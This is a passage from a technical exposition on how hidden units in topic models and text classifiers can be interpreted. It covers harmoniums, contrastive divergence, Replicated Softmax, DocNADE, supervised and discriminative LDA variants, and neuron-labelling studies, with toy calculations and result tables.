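In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) argued that a product of models can be more precise than a mixture. He called each multiplied model an "expert" and noted that a restricted Boltzmann machine is a product with one expert per hidden unit. Describing a face's shape, pose, expression and lighting takes about 35 numbers. In a mixture, each component has to be broad so that together they cover all possible faces, and the mixture can't be more precise than its components. In a product, each expert can constrain a few dimensions and leave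 the rest unconstrained. For sentences, he imagined one expert that enforces agreement between tenses and another that prefers size adjectives before colour adjectives.

In LDA, each occurrence of a word has exactly one topic, even when it is uncertain which one. An occurrence of "vote" in a harmonium can't be traced to a single unit, because every active unit affects every word.

Xing and colleagues thought this would help with short texts such as video captions, in which an important word may occur only once. LDA must either attribute that occurrence to a single topic or average over the possible topics, which takes some extra computation. They acknowledged that it was unclear whether the difference mattered much in practice.

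Multiplication also affects how a unit can be interpreted. The sport unit raises the probability of "goal" from 0.25 to 0.44 when it acts alone, but from 0.44 to 0.78 when the counting unit is on. In both cases it multiplies the odds of "goal" against "vote" by e², or about 7.4. A list of an LDA topic's most probable words describes what the topic produces, but a harmonium unit's largest weights show which words it makes more likely relative to others, and the words that result depend on which other units are on.

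### The normalising constant and contrastive divergence

The main difficulty is the normalising constant Z, which the sign ∝ in the joint distribution leaves out. Getting a probability requires dividing by Z, the sum of the exponential over every possible set of words and every state of the hidden units.

The sum Z is easy to compute for three-word documents and the single sport unit. With the unit off, each of the 4³ = 64 possible documents contributes 1. With the unit on, they contribute about 235 in total. So Z is about 299, and the probability of "goal match vote" is (1 + e) / 299, or about 0.0124. The unit would be on in 235/299, or 79%, of the documents the network generates, even though its bias is zero. With thousands of words in the vocabulary, dozens of words per document and dozens of hidden units, the sum has too many terms to compute.

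Generating a document from a product of experts is also hard. LDA's account of how documents are written is fictional, but a computer can follow it to generate one in a single pass. For a product of experts, Hinton described a procedure in which each expert independently generates a whole document, and all of them start again until they happen to produce the same one. This is far too slow to use, and he offered it to explain how such a model differs from a causal one. He recommended products of experts for perceptual systems "in which rapid inference is vital and generation is unnecessary".

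The constant also gets in the way of learning. To raise the probability of the training documents, each weight should change in proportion to a difference between two averages:

⟨n_w hⱼ⟩ in the data − ⟨n_w hⱼ⟩ in the model's own documents

Here n_w is the count of word w. The first average is easy to compute. The second requires samples from the model, which one can get by alternating between the two conditional distributions, drawing units from words and words from units, for a very long time. Hinton's alternative, contrastive divergence, stops after one round:

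1. Take a training document and draw the hidden units given its words.
2. Draw a new set of words given those units. This is the "reconstruction".
3. Compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the product of word count and unit in the document, minus the same product in the reconstruction.

Suppose the document is "goal match vote", the unit comes out on in step 1, and the reconstruction is "goal goal match". The unit's probability of being on is 0.73 for the document and σ(3) = 0.95 for the reconstruction. The difference for "goal" is 1 × 0.73 − 2 × 0.95 = −1.17, and for "vote" it is 1 × 0.73 − 0 = 0.73. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for "goal" falls from 1 to 0.88 and the weight for "vote" rises from −1 to −0.93. The reconstruction was more about sport than the document, and the update reduces this tendency. When reconstructions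 resemble the documents on average, the changes cancel out.

Contrastive divergence is approximate because Hinton left out one term of the derivative, which his simulations showed was small and seldom outweighed the others. Gehler and colleagues accepted the resulting small bias in the weights in exchange for much less random variation in the estimates. Training a harmonium thus relies on an approximation that LDA's inference doesn't need, but LDA needs its own approximation for each new document.

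### A harmonium for search

Welling and colleagues built their own topic model, a harmonium with normally distributed hidden units, each with a mean equal to the weighted sum of the words. They trained ten hidden units on 12,000 newsgroup postings, with a vocabulary of only 100 words, and used another 4,242 postings as queries. The postings came from four subject areas, and a retrieved posting counted as correct if it came from the same area as the query. The harmonium beat both latent semantic indexing and a direct comparison of weighted word counts, except when the system returned many documents.

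The network of Welling and colleagues also handled queries of one or two words, because it could estimate the missing words from the ones given. When they fixed the words "drive", "driver" and "car", the most probable words included "engine", "dealer", "honda" and "bmw". When they fixed "pc", "driver" and "program", the list began with "windows", "card", "dos" and "graphics". The network separated two senses of "driver" without assigning the word to a topic.

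Normal units are harder to read as themes than binary ones, because they can be negative. Summing out the hidden units gives

p(x) ∝ exp[ Σ αᵢ xᵢ + ½ Σ (Σ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ)² ]

with a squared sum for each unit j and a bias αᵢ for each word. The square removes the sign. If the toy unit were normal, with the same weights and no biases, "goal match goal" would have a sum of 3 and "vote tax vote" a sum of −3, and the unit would make both about 55 times as probable as "goal match vote". It would be an axis with sport at one end and politics at the other. Even the axes are partly arbitrary, since Welling and colleagues showed that rotating the weights leaves the probability of every document unchanged.

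### Words and pictures from news video

The dual-wing harmonium of Xing and colleagues has one layer of hidden units and two groups of inputs, or "wings". They took 1,078 shots from television news, each in one of five categories: aeroplanes, basketball, baseball, hockey and weather. The text wing recorded which of 1,894 words occurred in a shot's captions, and the picture wing held 166 colour features of a key image. The model used Poisson distributions for word counts and normal distributions for colours and hidden units. The mean of each hidden unit was a weighted sum of the inputs from both wings.

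Xing and colleagues trained a model with 20 hidden units and illustrated five of them, each with its top ten words and images from the five shots most strongly related to it. Three clearly matched weather news, basketball and aeroplanes. A fourth grouped shots of the same CNN presenter, probably because the images looked alike.

The fifth unit mixed basketball with weather and seemed at first to have no theme. However, the captions for both kinds of report included places such as New York and New Jersey, the number "sixth", and terms such as "losing". The unit reflected a real regularity in the words, but it is hard to call this a subject.

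They compared the models by feeding the hidden values to a standard classifier, varying the number of hidden units from 5 to 50. The dual-wing harmonium almost always made fewer errors than a classifier using all the original features, and it beat latent semantic indexing by a good margin. A version of LDA for captioned images was slightly better than every other model with 10 hidden units, but its errors rose sharply as units were added. A model that gave each shot a single topic did worse than the original features. The results for retrieval were similar. In suggesting caption words for an image, the harmonium beat the single-topic model by a smaller margin, and the LDA version came last.

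These comparisons used a small collection with five well-separated categories. Every model also learned from all the shots, including those used later for testing, but without their category labels. To check whether their result depended on stopping the training early, Xing and colleagues ran contrastive divergence for 7,000 steps instead of the usual 1,000, and retrieval kept improving.

### What "bidirectional" causes could be

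Xing and colleagues called the causal interpretation of their network "bidirectional". This interpretation rests on the two sets of conditional probabilities that define the network, one for words and colours given the hidden units and one for the hidden units given words and colours. Each set looks like the kind of rule that people read causally in a directed model.

Sampling can also alternate between the two recipes, drawing hidden units given the words and then words given the hidden units, as in contrastive divergence. A long enough run produces documents with the probabilities the model assigns them, and in this simulation the units and words do shape each other.

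However, being able to compute one thing from another doesn't show that either causes the other. We can calculate the probability that it has rained from the fact that the street is wet, and even sample from that probability, but hosing down the street doesn't cause rain. A causal claim is about what happens to one thing when somebody changes another, and the joint distribution of a harmonium doesn't determine that. Wang, Crammer and McCallum (2007), in *Undirected and Interpretable Continuous Topic Models of Documents*, raised a similar doubt about directed models, whose arrows "can arguably be set either way".

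The claim that hidden units and words shape each other is safest read as a claim about computation, that the model supports inference in both directions with one set of weights. On this reading, the unit that joined basketball to weather is not a mistake, because a feature only has to pick up words that occur in the same shots. If the unit were a hidden source of words, one would have to explain how a single source produces words about both. Xing and colleagues said that they did not mainly use the model to capture the exact meaning of the hidden factors, and they called it debatable whether negative amounts of a topic make sense.

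### Readable lists with negative words

Wang and colleagues wanted undirected topics that people could interpret, and said that to their knowledge no earlier undirected model had any. That claim is too strong, because undirected work from 2005 had already produced units for weather and basketball. But Wang and colleagues went further. They trained 20 hidden units on 1,740 papers from NIPS, a conference on neural networks and machine learning, and printed the words with the largest positive and negative weights.

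| Their label | Largest positive weights | Largest negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Neuroscience | cells, cell, firing, cortex | training, networks, error, network |
| Reinforcement Learning | learning, policy, reinforcement, control | image, data, images, recognition |
| Probabilistic Methods | data, model, mixture, gaussian | state, time, neuron, neural |

LDA has no counterpart to the last column of negative words. A topic in LDA can give a word a probability close to zero, but it can't reduce the contribution of another topic. The negative words here are typical of neighbouring subjects, and Wang and colleagues thought they helped to separate topics that are easily confused. But with a different training objective, the strongest negative entries for a topic they labelled "Neural Networks" were "itly", "construc", "nash" and "ination", most of which are broken pieces of words.

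They credited the readable lists to hidden units that are always positive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the units affect the words only through their logarithms, which are normally distributed and can be negative, so the distribution over documents is the same as with normal units. A more likely cause is their penalty on large weights, which pushes a weight towards zero unless the data support it.

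### Replicated Softmax against LDA

Document length was a practical obstacle for the early harmoniums. The model of Welling and colleagues had a separate weight for every combination of unit, word and count level, so five units on the NIPS papers required 818,940 parameters. The Poisson models of Xing and of Gehler needed only one weight for each pair of unit and word, but they did not constrain the expected counts to add up to the length of the document, and learning was unstable.

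In 2009 Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *Replicated Softmax*, solved this by giving every document its own small network, with one softmax unit for each word position. All positions and all documents share the same weights, so the toy network above is a Replicated Softmax with one hidden unit. For a document of D words with word counts n_w, the probability of a joint state is proportional to

exp[ Σ Wⱼ_w hⱼ n_w + Σ b_w n_w + D Σ aⱼ hⱼ ]

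where b_w and aⱼ are the biases of words and hidden units.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton called the factor D in the last term crucial, and the toy unit shows why. With zero bias, that unit is on in 79% of the three-word documents that the network would generate, but in more than 99.9% of the 20-word documents, because each extra word multiplies the total for "on" by 6.17 and the total for "off" by only 4. A bias of about −0.43 per word cancels this difference at every length, while a fixed bias could do so at only one.

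This model made a direct comparison with LDA possible. Xing and colleagues had thought it pointless to compare the perplexity of a Poisson harmonium with that of LDA, since the two distribute probability over different things. Replicated Softmax, like LDA, gives a probability to the words of a document of known length. Salakhutdinov and Hinton estimated the normalising constant with annealed importance sampling, a method that moves gradually from a simple distribution with a known constant to the complicated one. They reported these perplexities:

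| Collection | Single word distribution | LDA, 50 topics | LDA, 200 topics | Replicated Softmax, 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | 4385 | 3576 | 3391 | 3405 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1335 | 1091 | 1058 | 953 |
| Reuters news | 2208 | 1437 | 1142 | 988 |

When both models had 50 hidden variables, the undirected model, Replicated Softmax, outperformed LDA on all three collections. The margin was wide on Reuters, the largest collection, which has about 800,000 stories. On the NIPS papers, LDA with 200 topics did slightly better than Replicated Softmax with 50 units.

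In retrieval tests on the two larger collections, Replicated Softmax also beat LDA, especially for the first few documents returned. For each query, it needed one matrix multiplication followed by the logistic function, while LDA needed 1,000 passes of Gibbs sampling.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton computed each perplexity from only 50 test documents and an estimated constant. They also replaced each word count n with log(1 + n), rounded to the nearest whole number, so a word that occurred three times counted the same as one that occurred once. The perplexities therefore apply to these transformed counts.

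Srivastava, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2013), in *Modeling Documents with a Deep Boltzmann Machine*, trained the model again with 128 units and tested it on 1,000 documents from each collection. They obtained 965 on 20 Newsgroups, close to the earlier figure, and 1081 on Reuters, worse than the earlier 988. The test documents differed, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable, but the margin over LDA on Reuters is less certain than it appears in the first table.

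They also found that Replicated Softmax often retrieved poorly when the query document was short, which fits poorly with the idea that undirected models work best with few words. The problem matters in practice because half the postings in 20 Newsgroups have fewer than 35 words. To address it, they added a fixed number of unobserved words to every document, which steady the hidden units when there is little real text. With 100 such words, perplexity fell slightly, to 958 and 1060, and retrieval for short documents improved much more.

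Better prediction supports multiplication as a description of word counts but, as with LDA, it is weak evidence about what any one unit means.

### DocNADE: readable topics in one setting

Larochelle and Lauly, in *A Neural Autoregressive Topic Model*, removed the normalising constant altogether. Their model of 2012, DocNADE, puts the words of a document in some order, usually a random one, and predicts each word from the words before it. For position i it computes a layer of hidden units

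hᵢ = σ(c + Σ W_v), summed over the words v before position i,

and then uses a second set of weights V to turn hᵢ into probabilities for the next word. The probability of the document is the product of these predictions, and it is exact. Larochelle and Lauly derived the design from Replicated Softmax. If one approximates that model's prediction of the next word by an iterative procedure and stops after one round, the result has nearly this form.

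In the toy network, with W and V both equal to the old weights and no biases, the hidden unit has the value 0.5 before any word, 0.73 after "goal" and 0.88 after "goal match". The model gives "goal" a probability of 0.37, "match" 0.41 and "vote" 0.07, so the probability of the whole document is about 0.011. The order "vote goal match" has a probability of about 0.016, so the model isn't strictly a bag-of-words model. In practice, shuffling the words in the test documents changed the perplexity very little, with a standard deviation of 6.9 on 20 Newsgroups and 4.5 on Reuters.

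The undirected view depends on a symmetry in the harmonium, where the words that switch a unit on are also the words that it makes more probable. DocNADE has separate weights W and V, so the two sets of words can differ. Larochelle and Lauly described a unit by the ten words with the largest weights in W, which are the words that switch it on.

They printed four of these lists for a network with 50 hidden units trained on 20 Newsgroups, and read them as religion, space, sports and security. The space list contained "shuttle", "orbit", "lunar" and "nasa", and the sports list "season", "players", "nhl" and "league". All four themes are subjects of newsgroups in the collection, although the model was not given the newsgroup labels. As in LDA's "Education" topic, there were stray words, such as "rutgers", an American university, which appeared in the security list with "encryption", "crypto"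 and "nsa".

That network used the sigmoid, another name for the logistic function, so its hidden values lay between 0 and 1. In a longer paper, Lauly, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Document Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation*, also tried the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1, and networks with up to three hidden layers. The deeper networks, which used tanh, had the best perplexities:

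| Model with 50 hidden units | 20 Newsgroups | Reuters news |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 1091 | 1437 |
| Replicated Softmax | 953 | 988 |
| DocNADE | 896 | 742 |
| DeepDocNADE, 1 layer | 835 | 579 |
| DeepDocNADE, 2 layers | 877 | 552 |
| DeepDocNADE, 3 layers | 923 | 539 |

The DeepDocNADE scores benefit somewhat from averaging each document's probability over 256 word orders, but the improvement on Reuters is still large.

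Lauly and colleagues found the topics harder to understand when they used tanh or the deep version. They concluded that these networks captured the statistics of documents well, but that individual units did not match concepts people can easily interpret. On Reuters, the models that predicted best had units they found harder to read.

They did not explain why tanh mattered, but the harmoniums suggest a possible reason. A sigmoid unit is roughly absent at 0 and present at 1, like a theme that a document either has or lacks. A tanh unit at −1 shifts the predictions as strongly as at +1 but in the opposite direction, so it behaves more like the axis of a normal unit, and a list of its largest positive weights describes only one end. This can't fully explain the result in the deeper networks, where first-layer units affect the words only through further layers, and a unit's connections to the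 vocabulary no longer show its effect on the text.

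## The discriminative view: hidden units are predictors computed from the words

In the discriminative view, a hidden unit is a detector that takes the words of a document as input and returns a number. It is like a smoke alarm, which responds to smoke but does not produce it. People judge an alarm by whether it goes off when there is a fire, and the meaning of a unit likewise lies in what it helps to predict.

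Anyone who uses a topic model gets the topic shares by running a program on word counts, so the shares are computed from the words whatever one believes about how the words were produced. The discriminative view also requires less modeling. Ng and Jordan cite the advice of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, to solve a classification problem directly instead of solving a more general problem first. For example, a program can separate sports articles from political ones without a model of how journalists write.

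### Where the generative and discriminative readings meet

Suppose that every document has exactly one of two topics. Bayes' rule gives the odds of sport against politics as the prior odds multiplied by one ratio for every word in the document. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds of sport = log(π_s / π_p) + Σ n_w log(β_s,w / β_p,w), summed over the vocabulary.

Here π_s and π_p are the prior probabilities of the two topics, n_w is the count of word w, and β_s,w and β_p,w are its probabilities under sport and politics. The logistic function σ turns log odds into a probability, so

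p(sport | words) = σ(b + Σ n_w W_w), with W_w = log(β_s,w / β_p,w) and b = log(π_s / π_p).

This is the form of a logistic regression classifier. In the toy collection, it gives the scoring rule used earlier, with a weight of 2.2 for "goal" and "match" and −2.2 for "vote" and "tax". With equal priors, b is zero, so "goal match vote" again has a 0.9 probability of sport. If only one document in five were about sport, b would be −1.39 and the probability would fall to 0.69. With more than two topics, the softmax function replaces the logistic function. The formula for a binary unit in a harmonium also has the logistic form.

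The topics determine the weights, but the weights don't determine the topics. These two topics differ from the original pair:

| Topic | goal | match | vote | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Politics | 0.089 | 0.011 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

"Goal" is now eight times as common as "match" under both topics, but each word's probability ratio between the topics is still 9 or 1/9. The classifier therefore gives each document the same probability of sport as before. Someone who has only the classifier's weights can sort documents but can't tell which of the two tables describes the collection.

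### Why LDA has no such formula

In LDA a document mixes topics, and the simple sum no longer works. Consider the probability that the word "vote" came from the sport topic, with both values of α equal to 1 as before. The exact answers for three documents are:

| Document | Probability that "vote" came from sport | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| vote | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| goal vote | 0.16 | −1.65 |
| goal match vote | 0.22 | −1.25 |

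Adding "goal" raises the log odds by 0.55, and then adding "match" raises them by only 0.40, although the two words are equally probable under each topic. A logistic function with fixed weights would add the same amount both times. In LDA, a word's contribution depends on the other words. This dependence, called explaining away, also makes the exact posterior hard to compute.

Part of the formula still holds in variational inference. Given the current estimate γ of the document's topic mix, the log odds that a word came from topic s rather than topic p are the log ratio of the word's probabilities under the two topics, plus a bias, Ψ(γ_s) − Ψ(γ_p), shared by all words in the document. But γ depends on the words' topic probabilities, so the calculation has to iterate between the two.

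A neural network can learn to replace LDA's iterative inference. In *Learning from LDA using Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2015) fitted LDA to long news stories and newsgroup postings, then trained small networks to predict its topic proportions directly from the word counts. The networks were 10 to 200 times faster than LDA's inference. As inputs to a document classifier, their outputs worked about as well as LDA's when there were few topics, but less well when there were many.

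Zhang and colleagues also fed the network one word at a time and recorded which words activated each hidden unit most. For a topic about mining, LDA's top ten words included "said", "ounces" and "reuter", while the network's list had "zinc", "minerals" and "metal" in their place. Units that only compute something from words can therefore be as readable as topics, although these units had learned from a topic model.

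### Fitting the words or fitting the labels

Ng and Jordan's comparison of naive Bayes and logistic regression shows how the training goal affects the weights. Naive Bayes computes its weights from the word counts in each class, as in the derivation above, while logistic regression adjusts its weights to predict the labels as well as possible.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression give different results when the assumptions of naive Bayes are false. Suppose that "goal" and "match" always appear together, so that seeing both gives no more evidence than seeing either one. Naive Bayes still counts both and puts the odds of sport at 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Logistic regression can correct the odds by lowering the two weights to about 1.1 each. Each weight is then the word's share in a joint prediction rather than the logarithm of its probability ratio, and it would change if the other word were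 removed from the vocabulary.

Counting also explains why naive Bayes can learn from so few examples. It estimates each word probability separately, so all the estimates soon come close to their final values. To prove that the error settles equally fast, Ng and Jordan needed further conditions. These hold, for example, if many of the features carry information about the class and are independent within each class. They tested the prediction on 15 datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes usually did better at first, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. The exceptions were mostly datasets too small for logistic regression to catch up.

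Their formal analysis of logistic regression covered a version that minimises the number of classification errors, whereas most software minimises the logistic loss. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the analysis to the logistic loss and finds that the number of examples still has to grow at least in proportion to the number of features.

### Supervised LDA

The most obvious way to predict the star ratings of film reviews from topics is to fit LDA to the words and then train a classifier or regression on the topic shares. In *Supervised Topic Models*, Blei and McAuliffe (2010) explained why this can fail. The topics that best account for the words may be genres, but a useful predictor has to separate "excellent" from "terrible" in every genre.

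Their supervised LDA adds one step to LDA's procedure. After drawing the words, the model draws the rating from a normal distribution whose mean is

η₁z̄₁ + … + η_k z̄_k

where z̄ᵢ is the fraction of the document's words that came from topic i, and ηᵢ is a coefficient for that topic. (Other kinds of response use other distributions.) If the coefficients were 4 for sport and 1 for politics, a document with two sport words and one politics word would have an expected score of 3. Training maximises an approximation to the joint probability of words and ratings. For a new document, the program infers the topics from the words alone, exactly as in ordinary LDA, and then applies the coefficients.

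Blei and McAuliffe chose to make the rating depend on the topics that produced the actual words, not on the underlying proportions θ. If the rating depended on θ, the model could use some topics only to explain ratings and others only to explain words, which would make predictions worse. In their version, every topic that helps to predict the rating must also account for some of the words.

They fitted the model to 5,006 film reviews. With 12 topics, one topic with a high positive coefficient contained "powerful" and "complex", and one with a strongly negative coefficient contained "waste" and "unbearable". They also predicted the political tone of US Senate amendments, having estimated that tone from senators' votes. They measured performance by predictive R², the share of the variation in the response that the predictions account for, and compared the model with the lasso, a regression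 on word frequencies that sets many coefficients to zero.

| Collection | Lasso | Supervised LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 5,006 film reviews | 0.426 | 0.432 |
| 288 amendments, 109th Senate | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 213 amendments, 110th Senate | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Supervised LDA also beat the two-step method on all three collections. Each figure in the table is a method's best result across several settings, so it somewhat overstates the method's performance. The gain over the lasso was tiny on the reviews and large on the two small Senate collections, which fits Ng and Jordan's finding that generative models do best when examples are scarce.

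Joint training may produce almost the same topics as training without labels. In *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) traced this weakness to documents having many more words than labels. Each review has about 181 words after Blei and McAuliffe's filtering, but only one rating, so explaining the words slightly better raises the joint probability far more than getting the rating right. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of clinical prediction tasks in which supervised topic models had little or no advantage over plain LDA.

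One common remedy is to repeat each label many times, as if the document had 100 identical ratings. This doesn't solve the problem, because during training the model uses both words and label to infer the topics, while at prediction time it has only the words. Hughes and colleagues instead maximised

log p(words) + λ log p(label | words)

where the second term is the quality of a prediction made from the words alone. When λ is 1, this is ordinary joint training. Larger values give more importance to prediction. If one kept only the second term, the topics would no longer have to describe the words at all, and documents without labels would be useless for training. With the combined objective, Hughes and colleagues matched logistic regression on sentiment and health-record tasks while still obtaining interpretable topics.

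### DiscLDA and maximum-margin topics

*DiscLDA* (Lacoste-Julien, Sha and Jordan) uses two training objectives. It fits the topics to the words, much as LDA does. It also gives each class a matrix that redistributes a document's topic proportions, and chooses these matrices to maximise the probability of the labels given the words.

In the simplest version, the matrices are fixed in advance. For the 20 Newsgroups collection, each of the 20 groups had five topics of its own and all groups shared another ten, for a total of 110. The topics specific to the baseball group had "games", "baseball", "runs" and "braves" among their top words. The shared topics contained neutral words such as "people", "wrote", "question" and "find".

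A standard classifier had an error rate of 25% with LDA's topic proportions as input and 20% with DiscLDA's. The improvement came from using the labels to reserve topics for each class, since the matrices were not trained to predict labels in this experiment. A second experiment trained the matrices to separate postings about atheism from postings in a similar group on religion, and the error fell from 20% to 17%.

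*MedLDA* (Zhu, Ahmed and Xing, 2009) keeps a margin between classes, as support vector machines do. It penalises any shortfall when the correct class of a training document does not score at least 1 point higher than every other class, on average over the hidden variables. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and LDA's usual measure of how badly the topics explain the words.

The topics then depend mainly on LDA's objective and on the documents that are hard to classify. A document's label influences the topics of its words only when its margin is too small, in which case training moves the words towards topics that favour the correct class. Zhu and colleagues found that this concentrated each class on fewer topics. Two topics covered most of the postings in the computer graphics group, for example, whereas LDA spread them over several variations of the same topic.

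For classification, Zhu and colleagues reported only gains relative to LDA followed by a support vector machine. Their model did better than that baseline, supervised LDA and DiscLDA, although with all 20 newsgroups the gain was substantial only with about 80 topics or more. On the film reviews, it did slightly better than supervised LDA, mainly with 15 topics or fewer. A regression on raw word frequencies had a predictive R² of 0.458, below both models. Blei and McAuliffe reported a lower score, 0.432, for supervised LDA, so the two experiments were evidently set up differently and their scores can't be compared.

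### Logistic LDA

All these models still describe how the words arise. *Discriminative Topic Modeling with Logistic LDA* (Korshunova, Fedoryszak and colleagues, 2019) removed that description in order to assign topics to images and tweets as well as words. A generative model of images would have to learn many pixel details that have nothing to do with the topic.

Their starting point was the loop in LDA's inference. The update for one word needs only a score for each topic, to which it adds the shared bias. In LDA the scores are the logarithms of the word probabilities β. Logistic LDA gets them from a classifier, which can be a neural network:

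φₙ = softmax(f(xₙ) + Ψ(γ)), with γ = α + Σ φₙ

where xₙ is a word, tweet or image, and f(xₙ) is the list of its scores. For the toy collection, the classifier could be this table:

| Topic | goal | match | vote | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Politics | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The columns of this table add up to 1 because each word has a distribution over topics, whereas the rows of LDA's table add up to 1 because each topic is a distribution over words. If f is the logarithm of the numbers in this table, the loop ends at the same mix as before, 61% sport and 39% politics. Both earlier tables of word probabilities produce this same table, so it contains no information about how often "goal" occurs.

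Without labels, this model can achieve a high probability by giving everything in the collection the same topic, because unlike LDA it doesn't have to account for the words. To prevent this, Korshunova and colleagues had to add a term that rewards the use of all topics. The remaining guidance comes from how the data are grouped, since the model favours assigning the same few topics to words from one document or images from one board. This was enough to find readable topics in 20 Newsgroups. One began with "bmw", "motor", "car" and "honda". Another combined "spacecraft", "orbit" and "rocket" with "ship" and "shipping", perhaps because the network's input represented words numerically, with similar values for words that have related uses.

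With labels, training can adjust the network directly to predict them. Korshunova and colleagues reached 84.4% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups this way, compared with 82.2% when they trained the same model with the general variational objective. A support vector machine on weighted word counts had 82.9%, and the best neural classifier at the time 86.5%. They also predicted the communities that Twitter users belonged to and the topics of single tweets, from a list of 300 topics:

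| Model | Community of the author | Topic of the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, one tweet at a time | 26.6% | 32.4% |
| Neural network, majority vote over tweets | 35.0% | – |
| Supervised LDA | 33.1% | 25.4% |
| Logistic LDA | 38.7% | 35.6% |

Logistic LDA had the same inputs as the neural networks, so its advantage over them came from letting an author's other tweets influence the topic of each tweet. Its gap to LDA is harder to interpret, because LDA used raw words, while the other models used numerical representations that already contained information about meaning.

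### A good predictor need not be a theme

Any word that helps predict a label can end up in a unit, whether or not it belongs to a theme. The DiscLDA experiment on atheism and religion produced a topic for the atheism group with the top words "peace", "umd", "mangoe", "god", "thing", "language", "cs" and "wingate". Some of these look like pieces of an e-mail address and a surname. A frequent contributor's name is strong evidence of which newsgroup a posting came from, but it isn't a theme. Ordinary topic models also pick up such words, as the "rutgers" in DocNADE's security list suggests, but discriminative training favors them because they separate the classes.

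A detector's weights also depend on the alternative topics. The word "goal" has a weight of 2.2 in favour of football when the alternative is politics, but zero when the alternative is a hockey topic that uses "goal" equally often. Both detectors could be labelled "football", even though the second gives no weight to a word that most readers would put near the top of a list about football.

In larger neural networks, a unit often has no single subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes repeated findings that individual neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Such a network can predict well even if one word can accurately describe few of its units.

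A label used for prediction can at least be shown to be wrong. If a model gives documents a 0.9 probability of being about sport, readers should judge about nine in ten of them to be about sport, and anyone can test this on new documents. Researchers apply the same standard to probes, the small classifiers they train on a language model's internal activations.

This reply is convincing for a model's output but less so for its hidden units. Classification accuracy measures all the units together, and a model can be accurate with units that nobody can name. But predictive training doesn't have to make topics less readable. *Prediction Focused Topic Models via Feature Selection* (2019) reports that extending supervised LDA with a procedure for selecting relevant words improved both its predictions and the coherence of its topics.

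Themes can also be used to describe a predictor that does not contain them. Oved, Feder and Reichart (2019), in *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players*, trained neural networks on 1,337 interviews with 36 basketball players to predict how their play in the next game would differ from their recent average. They then fitted LDA to the interviews and checked which topics were associated with each prediction. The best text model's predictions were most closely related to topics that made intuitive sense for the task. The networks contained no LDA topics, so these topics are labels for a correlation.

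### Testing the units of a news classifier

Testing a single unit requires proposing a label and checking it on new text. Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, did this for a neural network that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech with 90% accuracy. Its last hidden layer has 64 units. For each unit, they collected the articles that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that left it at 20% or less. They looked for words typical of the first group but not of the second, and converted these into nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English.

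Of the 64 units, 11 never became active or yielded no usable nouns. For each of the other 53, the language model GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences that contained the proposed concepts and 20 that did not. A label passed if at least 80% of the sentences with the concepts activated the unit strongly. On the first half of the sentences, 31 labels passed, and 25 of those passed again on the second half. For 23 of the 25, the difference between the two kinds of sentence was statistically significant.

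About a third of the units had a label that survived the test. This is evidence that labels can be more than guesses, but the test was rough, with ten sentences of each kind per round. The labels also suggest that the units detect something less specific than themes. Seven of the 25 units had nearly the same label, a combination of "iraq", "baghdad" and "gaza_strip". Another seven had labels about leagues, games and similar activities, and most of the rest had labels about software or companies. These groups closely match the four classes the network had to predict. A unit labelled "iraq" may detect world news in a collection where much of the world news was about Iraq, and Das and colleagues did not separately test whether foreign news from elsewhere also activated it. They concluded that the concepts influence the network's output, but they measured only activations, and showing influence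 would require changing the units.

More recent studies of text classifiers often examine the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large set. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows how each feature's strength relates to the predicted probability of each class, and which classes the model confuses when the feature is active. One feature of the paper's news classifier responds to sports statistics, a narrower topic than the class "sport".

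*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) builds the predictive goal into the features. It sets aside a small group of features and trains a classifier on them to reproduce a language model's decisions, while the remaining features only help to rebuild the activations. Supervised LDA was designed to avoid this separation, so that the topics that predict the label also explain the words.

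## The summary view: topics are useful descriptions and nothing more

Blei and colleagues introduced LDA in 2003 and explained in a footnote that they used the word "topics" to appeal to people's intuitions about text. They made "no epistemological claims" about the hidden variables beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions over words, so a topic need not reflect what any writer had in mind. Their stated goal was to find short descriptions of documents that let a computer process a large collection efficiently and still support tasks such as classifying documents, summarising them and judging their similarity.

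On this view, a topic resembles an average. If the average household in a town has 2.4 people, no household has that size, but the average isn't wrong. It is useful for planning the water supply and less useful for deciding how many bedrooms each house needs.

### What a summary keeps and loses

In the toy collection, LDA turned "goal match vote" into a mix of 61% sport and 39% politics. The two shares add up to 1, so one number replaces four word counts. The document "goal goal tax" gets the same number, because "goal" and "match" are interchangeable in the toy topics, as are "vote" and "tax". The number is still enough to separate sports reports from political ones, but not to find reports about tax, because it doesn't distinguish "tax" from "vote".

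Blei and Lafferty used such summaries to find related articles. They measured the distance between documents d and f from their topic proportions:

distance = Σ (√θ_d,k − √θ_f,k)², summed over the topics k.

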